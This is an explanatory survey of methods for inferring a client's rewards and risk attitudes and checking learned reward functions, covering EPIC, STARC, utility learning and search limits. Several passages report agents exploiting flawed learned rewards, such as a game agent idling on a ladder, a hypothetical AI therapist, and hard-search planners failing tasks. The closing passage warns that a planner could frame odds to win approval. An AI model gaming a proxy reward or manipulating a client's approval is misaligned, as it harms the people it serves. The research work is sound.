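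A rational person may do the same thing whatever she wants, and then her behaviour contains no information about her wants. In one test, a simulated driver had to merge between two cars. She had one of four preferences, which differed in how much she valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way with all four. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead merged if they valued speed less, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they valued it enough.

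The table shows how well a program that knew the driver's planning horizon could infer her preference. The second column gives the average log loss (−ln of the probability assigned to the true preference) converted back into a probability. The other two columns come from a different inference method. One compares the inferred preferences with the true ones, and the other measures how well a car drives when it plans with the inferred preferences.

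| Steps planned ahead | Probability given to the true preference | Similarity to the true preferences (maximum 1) | Normalised reward from using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among four equally likely preferences would also give the true one a probability of 25%, so the program learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. We would expect the other two figures if the driver went off the road for two of the four preferences when planning three steps ahead, and for one of the four when planning five.

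Chan and colleagues express this as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward:

$$I(R;\pi)=H(R)-H(R\mid\pi)$$

H(R) is the uncertainty about the reward before seeing the policy, and H(R|π) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. In some problems, rational behaviour provably gives no information about the reward, while some biased behaviour identifies it completely. Noise can have the same effect, as it does in preference comparisons.

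They also tested 20 small random planning problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, every kind of bias except the one modelled on prospect theory was, at some strength, more informative than rational behaviour. That bias transforms each reward, counting losses more heavily, but leaves probabilities unchanged. Someone with this bias still plans perfectly for the transformed rewards, so there is little reason for her behaviour to vary more with what she wants. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that loss aversion helps inference, and it didn't test the probability weighting of cumulative prospect theory (CPT).

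Failing to model a person's bias can harm inference more than the bias itself does. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisily rational, the inference was sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she plans too few steps ahead to notice a larger one. A program that treats her as noisily rational assumes she considered both, so it infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her. Each further observation can make the program more confident in this mistaken inference.

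An approximate model of a person's bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. In many cases, a program that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as heavy discounting in place of a fixed horizon, helped. But learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still requires a precise model. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that the program would know their bias.

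None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because the simulations give the program the planner, or something close to it, so it only has to infer the reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that methods that model human error also assume the person's policy stays fixed. A commuter who has just moved to the city may avoid the back road because she hasn't tried it yet, so her choices in the first month are poor evidence of what she wants.

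### Fitting loss aversion to behaviour

The methods so far treat risk attitudes as an obstacle to learning the reward. A planner meant to act on a person's utility function needs to learn the risk attitude itself. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Methods*, model the person as someone who learns the value of each action by trial and error, and who reacts more strongly to some surprises than to others. If Q(s,a) is her current estimate of the value of action a in state s, then after each step she revises it by

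$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\;u\Big(r+d\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)$$

where η is a small learning rate and d is the discount factor. The expression in brackets is the surprise, meaning how much better things went than she expected. In ordinary reinforcement learning, u leaves the surprise unchanged. Here it can have the shape of prospect theory's value function, with her own expectation as the reference point.

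Her estimate settles where the average of u is zero. Take the 80% chance of $130 and suppose that disappointments count double. If she values the gamble at q, a win is a surprise of 130 − q and a loss is a surprise of −q, so

$$0.8\,(130-q)=0.2\times 2q$$

and q is about $87. She therefore takes the sure $100. In CPT with a reference point of zero, loss aversion had no effect on this choice, because nothing counted as a loss. In this model winning nothing is a loss relative to what she expected, and a loss-aversion coefficient above 1.2 is enough to make her cautious.

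To fit the model, the program starts with initial parameters for u, computes the resulting values, and converts them into action probabilities with the noisily rational formula. It then adjusts the parameters to make the observed actions more probable, and repeats the process. Each adjustment requires the slope of every Q value with respect to every parameter, which Ratliff and Mazumdar compute with a recursion much like the Bellman equation. Their guarantees don't cover prospect theory's own value function, which becomes infinitely steep at the reference point when its exponents are below 1, so they also try a logarithmic function with a similar shape.

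The method was tested on simulated people crossing a grid, with 10,000 runs per person. For people with a prospect-theory value function, the learned action probabilities differed from the true ones by an average of 0.026 to 0.144, with the largest error for the most cautious person. The method correctly identified each person's most likely path.

They also deliberately fitted the wrong function. For one person with a prospect-theory value function, the logarithmic function had a smaller average error than the correct function (0.021 against 0.026), although it exaggerated her caution and got her most likely path wrong. An exponential function got the path right but had a larger average error, 0.095. A close match to somebody's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the program has found the right value function.

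A second test used real prices and travel times from Uber in Washington, but simulated passengers. At each moment a passenger could take a ride at the current price or wait. At the start, with the price at 2.2 times normal, a passenger who was cautious about gains took the ride 10% of the time, a risk-neutral one 17% and a risk-seeking one 21%. The program estimated 9%, 18% and 23%. These tests show that the method can recover a model when the simulated person follows it, but they do not provide evidence that real passengers follow it.

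### The feasible set of utility functions

In Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, a person's choice depends only on the present state. But someone who maximises the expected utility of her total reward may choose differently with €1,000 in hand than with nothing. Planning in an enlarged state space allows for this, and so does Lazzati and Metelli's model of behaviour. They assume that the person maximises the expected utility of her total reward, and that the program is given the rewards but not her utility function U. They call the problem of inferring U from her behaviour "utility learning". The rewards describe the task and U describes her attitude to risk, so a planner could reuse U on another task.

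A person's behaviour usually fits many utility functions, so it narrows down her utility function without determining it. This is called partial identifiability. To fix the scale, Lazzati and Metelli set the utility of zero reward to 0 and the utility of the largest possible total reward to that total. The feasible set then contains every continuous, increasing utility function U under which her policy is optimal.

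Suppose a program sees the client take $100 over an 80% chance of $130. With U(0) = 0 and U(130) = 130, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 130 = 104, so U(100) could be anything from 104 to 130. Values of 110 and 125 both fit her choice, but they lead to different predictions if the chance of winning rises to 90%. The gamble's expected utility is then 117, so she would gamble if U(100) is 110 and take the $100 if it is 125.

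Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen whether the new problem has different probabilities or different rewards. Even in the original problem, with a reward of at most 1 per step, a policy that is almost ideal under one feasible utility function can fall at least 1 short of the best under another. A planner that picks an arbitrary feasible utility function may therefore serve the client badly even if all its data are correct.

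Watching her in several environments helps, because U has to explain all her choices at once.

| Chance of winning $130 | Her choice | Implied value of U(100) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $100 | at least 104 |
| 90% | gamble | at most 117 |
| 85% | $100 | at least 110.5 |

After three observations, U(100) lies between 110.5 and 117. The program has in effect run a standard gamble, using the person's everyday choices instead of asking questions. The observations reveal very little about U(50), because none of the choices involved $50. Lazzati and Metelli prove that U becomes unique if the program has all the deterministic optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. No real person could supply that much data, but a planner may need an accurate U only around the sums it will handle.

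The approach also has the same weakness as the standard gamble. If the same client prefers a 20% chance of $130 to a 25% chance of $100, as the certainty effect predicts, then U(100) can be at most 104. This contradicts the table, so the feasible set is empty. Adding more environments narrows the set towards the right answer only if she maximises expected utility.

### Two algorithms and fifteen participants

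Lazzati and Metelli provide one algorithm that tests a proposed utility function and another that finds one. The first, CATY-UL, measures how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under U:

$$C(U)=\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}[U]$$

For the client who takes the $100 when the chance of winning is 80%, C(U) is 104 − 100 = 4 if U is a straight line and 0 if U is a square root rescaled to the same end points. The algorithm computes the first term by planning and estimates the second from her observed totals. It adds up C(U) over all the environments and accepts U if the sum is below a threshold the designer sets. Totals can take a huge number of values, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid.

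The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, starts from any utility function, computes the best policy for it, and compares the totals that this policy produces with the person's. Writing η* and η_person for the two distributions, it updates U by

$$U\leftarrow\text{Proj}\big[\,U-\alpha\,(\eta^{*}-\eta_{\text{person}})\,\big]$$

This raises the utility of totals she reaches more often than the computed policy does, and lowers the utility of totals she reaches less often. "Proj" then moves the result to the nearest function that never decreases and is not too steep. If the utility function starts as a straight line, the best policy for the client gamble never ends with $100, but she always does. With α at 5, one update raises U(100) from 100 to 105, which is enough to explain her choice. After many rounds, the algorithm returns the average of the functions it has produced. Halving the error it guarantees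 takes sixteen times as many rounds.

To test the model on people, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a game with five moves and four levels. At each move, a player could do one of three things: collect the level's payment, which ranged from €0 to €500; collect double the payment but risk a one in five chance of dropping a level; or collect nothing for a one in three chance of moving up. The questions varied the level, the move and the money earned so far, and nobody played for real money.

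Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on how much money they had already earned, a dependence that earlier IRL models cannot represent. This supports using models that account for past reward, but it doesn't show that the participants were maximising expected utility. A moving reference point could produce the same dependence, and so could careless answers to a long list of similar questions.

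They then compared four utility functions by how far each participant's policy fell short of the best achievable expected utility.

| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root (cautious) | 13% |
| The participant's own, from a standard gamble | 22% |
| Straight line | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

A single cautious utility function, the square root, described the group better on average than the functions elicited from each participant with the standard gamble. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people find it hard to apply their attitude to single gambles to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. Probability weighting is another possible reason, since it distorts answers to the standard gamble. Results also varied widely between participants. For one, the standard-gamble function had a shortfall of 2%, compared with 25%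 for the square root.

All four functions fitted two participants' answers to within about 1%. Those answers were equally consistent with risk aversion, risk neutrality and risk seeking, so a planner that learned from this game alone would have no basis for choosing investments for them. The same ambiguity arose with another participant, for whom the utility function TRACTOR-UL found depended on its starting point.

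### Learning the reward and the utility function together

Lazzati and Metelli leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and utility functions together. They describe earlier methods that attempt this, but those methods use a less general model of the environment or assume that people's choices don't depend on past reward. Tung and colleagues also estimate reward weights and risk parameters together, though from preference comparisons. They measure only whether the estimates lead to good choices.

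Inferring reward and utility together is difficult because two explanations fit the commuter's route. She may strongly dislike the crossing and have a straight-line utility, or she may have a curved utility and not mind the crossing at all. Under Lazzati and Metelli's model, attitude to risk doesn't affect choices when nothing in the environment is random, so a program could learn her reward from risk-free choices and then her utility function from risky ones. If she chooses the 40-minute route over the 65-minute detour even when a stop is certain, the 30-minute penalty cannot be right, and the program should look for the explanation in her attitude to risk.

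This depends on her making riskless choices without systematic error. That assumption is reasonable when she compares two journey times, but less so when she considers a pension plan or a long list of fees. In Oprea's experiments, people misjudged even the riskless sets of boxes, although his critics attributed much of this to confusion about the instructions.

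## Checking an inferred utility function

A planner that acts on a learned utility function needs evidence that the function matches the client's own. Nobody can observe her true utility function directly, so a designer can only test what the learned one implies, such as which choices she will make or which plan suits her best. Some of these tests are much easier to pass than others.

### Predicting her choices

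The easiest test is to set aside some of the client's choices, perhaps one in ten, fit the function to the rest and count how many of the held-out choices it predicts. A low score shows that something is wrong, but a high score is weaker evidence that the function is right. The held-out choices resemble the ones used for fitting, and several utility functions may explain all of the choices, as with the client who took $100 over an 80% chance of $130.

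It is harder to predict what the tourist will want in an unfamiliar situation. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned reward that ranks the best of three options correctly but reverses the other two. Suppose the tourist likes the museum best, then the park, then the café, but the program has learned museum, café, park. It plans correctly while the museum is open, but when the museum closes for the day, it sends her to the café instead of the park.

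Good behaviour can hide a bad reward function even when the environment stays the same. Gleave and colleagues trained several learning programs in a simulated maze, including two that used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains a policy alongside the reward. These two policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 on the true reward, about as well as a policy trained directly on it (−5.2). But policies trained from scratch on the two learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards were apparently adequate only for the movements that the original policies made.

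A new environment also reveals only the differences that affect behaviour there. Two of Gleave and colleagues' reward functions for a small grid lead to the same route if every move succeeds, but to different routes if the agent may slip off a cliff. Tests without randomness would miss this difference and the client's entire attitude to risk.

### The distance between two reward functions

Another weakness of testing a reward through the behaviour it produces is that the planner may be responsible for a poor result. A designer who knows the true reward, as in a simulation, can avoid this problem by comparing the inferred reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the choices will change. Doubling every reward leaves all the choices the same, but if the rewards are very small, reversing their signs reverses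 every choice with hardly any change in the numbers.

Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes such irrelevant differences before it compares the functions:

$$D(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\big(C(R_A),\,C(R_B)\big)}{2}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of rewards over a sample of possible steps. Multiplying either set by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change ρ. The operation C removes potential shaping, in which the agent receives extra reward for entering a state and loses the same amount (apart from discounting) for leaving it. C does this by adding the discounted average reward available in the next state and subtracting the average reward available in the present one. The distance is 0 for functions that differ only in these ways, and 1 for exact opposites.

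A small EPIC distance limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward, but only loosely. With a discount factor of 0.95, the limit is at least 320 times the distance, multiplied by a measure of reward size. The sampled steps must also include the places where the functions differ. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze with a reward called Mirage, which matches the true one except for a bigger reward at a spot far from the goal. The distance was 0.017 with steps from random movement, 0.00005 with steps from an expert, and 0.397 with a mixture of both. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

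*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) tied reward distance more closely to regret by accounting for how the environment works. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. It also bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. In 49,152 comparisons on small random problems, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC.

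Both measures are harder to compute in large environments. When Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm, they got 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance was 0. They got 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reverse of the true reward. These estimates put the rewards in the right order, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 would not know that the match was perfect. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the designer has sampled few of the possible steps.

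STARC also treats a certain €75 and an even chance of €150 or nothing as the same reward, because their averages are equal, although a cautious client would prefer the certain €75. That is correct for a planner that maximises expected reward, but not for one that maximises a curved utility function. A designer could restore the difference by adding the running total to the state and giving the utility as a reward at the end. Lazzati and Metelli compare utility functions more directly, by the largest gap between the expected utilities that two functions assign to the same policy. They prove that two functions can explain the same behaviour equally well and still have a gap as large as 1, when no single step has a reward above 1. A utility function that predicts a client's choices could therefore still be a poor way to evaluate somebody else's plan for her. EPIC and STARC don't help with perceived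 utility, because a cumulative prospect theory (CPT) value isn't an average over runs.

With a real client, there is no true utility function to compare the inferred one against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing functions learned by different methods or from different data, on the grounds that a large cluster of similar results is more likely to be right. But functions learned from the same person's answers can share a mistake.

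### A means mistaken for an end

Regret measures how much the client loses because of an error, and a small error can lose her everything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in an example with three states. An agent begins in a waiting state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. From there it can either stay or go on to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the waiting state.

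Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving is 1% per step. Always heading for the goal earns 0.97 per step on average, the best possible result. Suppose also that the learned function is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Under that function, staying on the stone forever earns 5 per step and heading for the goal earns only 1.03. The planner therefore stays on the stone and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Yet the EPIC distance between the two functions is only about 0.03 if the three states are weighted equally. Any learned value for the stone above about 1 would also keep the planner there.

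Ordinary preference learning can produce this error. When people compare short clips, they may consider where each clip leaves the agent as well as what happens in it, so a clip that ends on the stone looks good. The standard method assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method learns the value of being in each state and uses that value as the reward for being there. The learned function would then predict held-out comparisons as well as any function could, so the first test would not reveal the error.

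In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for compulsive handwashing. It learns that a minute without washing is a good sign, and keeps producing such minutes without curing the patient. A shaped reward would avoid the problem, because the agent would gain nothing by staying. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

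### What harder search does to a learned reward

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this kind of regret in simulated robots. Their planner started from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, it made 256 noisy variations of the policy's next 20 actions and scored each one with a reward learned from preference comparisons. It then averaged the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and took the first action of the averaged sequence.

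The temperature sets how hard the planner searches. If one plan scores 0.1 more than another, it gets 3% more weight at a temperature of 3 (gentle search) and about 22,000 times the weight at 0.01 (hard search). The planner used the exact simulator to predict each plan's outcome, so a wrong model of the world could not cause its failures. The table gives the average true reward per run, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

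| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
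| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

With human labels, hard search cut the true reward by 76% compared with the cloned policy. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and the drawer never opened. Across the tasks, the learned rewards correctly predicted between 75% and 97% of held-out comparisons, and the reward that led to the worst result was the one with 97% accuracy.

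Search did not always do harm, and in a window-opening task it raised the true reward from 295 to between 375 and 392. Some of the hopper's loss was also not due to the learned reward. The hopper did badly with the true reward too, probably because a 20-step plan ends before the fall it causes.

A reward can be accurate on held-out pairs and still be very bad for planning. Suppose it badly overrates one plan in a hundred and ranks all the others perfectly. At least 98% of random pairs contain no overrated plan, so its held-out accuracy is at least 98%. But a planner that draws 256 plans has a 92% chance of drawing at least one overrated plan, and hard search will pick it. The risk recurs at each step, when the planner draws another 256 plans.

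The planner's variations are also much more alike than the pairs people usually label. For the drawer with 500 labels, the learned reward predicted 88% of held-out comparisons, but its correlation with the true reward over the planner's own variations was only 0.07. The person who labelled the 300 drawer pairs answered "can't tell" for 55. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used the true order but left out those 55 close pairs, it never did.

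### Limiting the search with 100 comparisons

Bakshi and Bose propose to search only as hard as the learned reward deserves. Let Δ̂ be the improvement that the learned reward predicts from reweighting the N plans, and σ the spread of its errors across those plans. The true improvement is then at least

$$\hat\Delta-\sigma s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i (w_i-1)^2}$$

where wᵢ is the weight on plan i relative to an equal share, so s measures how far the planner has moved from treating all plans alike. Putting all the weight on the best of 256 plans gives an s of about 16, while spreading it over the best 64 gives 1.7. If scores follow a bell curve, the best plan looks about 2.8 standard deviations better than average, so the guarantee is positive only if σ is below 0.18 standard deviations. For the best 64 together, σ can be as high as 0.73.

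The rule picks the weights with the largest guaranteed improvement, and σ is estimated from a test on the planner's own plans. A person picks the better plan in each of 100 pairs, and the designer counts how many pairs the learned reward orders the same way. If they agree on 90 pairs, the estimate of σ is 31% of the spread in scores, and the planner can search quite hard. If they agree on 60, the estimate is 95%, and the planner can search very little. If they agree on 50 or fewer, the planner doesn't search at all.

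When the ranking used the true reward, the arm succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. With human labels, the planner did not search under the rule. The rule is better for limiting search than for improving plans, because it beat the cloned policy on only one of the five rows in the table, the hopper. Labelling the planner's own attempts helped most. With half of the 500 drawer labels used for this, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five learned rewards raised the score to 975, higher than the cloned policy's.

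A real client would have to rank the pairs herself, which can make the check fail. One author ranked 100 pairs to test the reward learned from his own labels. The rule relied too heavily on that reward, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's ranking, it opened in all 10. Each author had called about 70% of the pairs ties, and correcting for the ties also brought success in all 10 runs. But no correction of this kind can reveal a bias that affects both the labels and the check, such as a client's tendency to overweight small risks.

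The paper is a preprint, the tasks are simulated, and most of its figures come from 10 runs. Its two authors supplied all the human labels for the drawer and the plate. Still, planning with a learned model of the simulator and learning the drawer reward from camera images each gave similar losses.

### A driver's test for machines

A designer may also want to check a system that somebody else built. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short set of questions that any misaligned robot would fail, which they compare to a driver's test. They assume that the client's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In every state, the best action must beat each worse one, and each such comparison gives an inequality that the robot's weights have to satisfy:

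$$w'\cdot(\Phi_{\text{best}}-\Phi_{\text{worse}})>0$$

where w′ is the robot's list of weights and Φ adds up the discounted features that follow from an action. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and the test keeps only the rest. In one example, a robot on an island earns 50 at its goal, loses 1 on an ordinary square and loses 50 in the water. Two questions are enough. The robot must prefer reaching the goal to crossing more ordinary squares, and ordinary squares to water.

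In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from the answers of a simulated person. One six-question test classified every reward function correctly. A pilot test built from real people's answers was right 72% of the time. Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can design environments and see the robot's whole policy needs only two environments to verify the robot's values in every environment with the same states and reward.

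These guarantees require a robot that plans perfectly for some reward function, and the short tests also require it to use the client's features. Passing proves less if the tester can only watch what the robot does, because the robot might act differently in the same state next time. The questions in the island and driving tests compare fixed courses of events. Every increasing utility function of total reward ranks these in the same order, so a robot could pass and still take risks that the client would refuse. A test of attitude to risk has to include gambles, preferably with sums and odds like those the robot will handle.

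### Whether her attitude to risk stays the same

A planner that maximises perceived utility also needs a check that its parameters are stable, because they are useful only if they still describe the client next month. Tversky and Kahneman's students were only moderately consistent between sessions. In *Cognitive Models of Risky Choice* (2012), Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur fitted CPT to people's choices in two sessions a week apart. The two sessions' parameters were correlated, and individual parameters predicted choices better than one set for everybody. *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (Zeisberger, Vrecko and Langer, 2012) tested 86 people twice, a month apart. The group's parameters barely changed, but about a third of the individuals' parameters changed significantly.

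The change matters only if it affects the planner's plans. With the other parameters at their 1992 medians, the planner chooses the sure $100 over the 80% chance of $130 at any γ from 0.61 to 0.9, so a shift within that range doesn't affect this choice. For the commuter's traffic lights, moving the loss-aversion coefficient from 1.2 to 2 reverses the decision. A designer can therefore make one plan with each session's parameters and calculate how much each plan loses when evaluated with the other session's parameters.

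Changes in wording are a harder test. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. CPT can describe both preferences by moving the reference point, but a planner has to act on one of them.

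An inferred utility function also depends on how it is measured. In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues measured the risk attitudes of 1,507 people with six tasks. People who took more risks than others in one task did not reliably do so in others, and their CPT parameters were also inconsistent across tasks. If a client's parameters vary this much with the task, the designer could treat the estimates as a range and choose a plan that does acceptably well across it, as Regan and Boutilier's planner does with uncertain rewards.

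### Whether she endorses the plan

The most direct test is to show the client the plan and ask whether she wants it. This can catch errors that all the other tests miss, including a goal that nobody thought to put in the model. She should answer before she knows how the plan turns out, because a client who has just lost money may reject a gamble she was right to accept. Her approval is also weak evidence if she sees only part of what the system will do.

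To check a model of perceived utility, the designer should show her the true odds and two plans, one that maximises her CPT value and one that maximises expected utility with undistorted probabilities. In the insurance example, she would learn that 100 such policies cost $4,000 and cover about $2,500 of losses. If she then drops the insurance, a planner that kept buying it would be repeating what she considers a mistake. If she keeps it, the designer has a reason to respect the preference. When people saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, some changed their choices and others kept them, so the designer can't assume which she will do.

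Stating the odds once is not enough, because CPT's parameters come from the choices of people who could already see the odds. The total over 100 policies makes the cost clearer, but it also describes a repeated gamble to someone who may face the risk only once. The designer should therefore show her both the single year and the total, and be wary if her answer depends on which she sees. Somebody other than the planner should choose the wording, because the planner could otherwise learn to present the odds in whichever way wins her approval.
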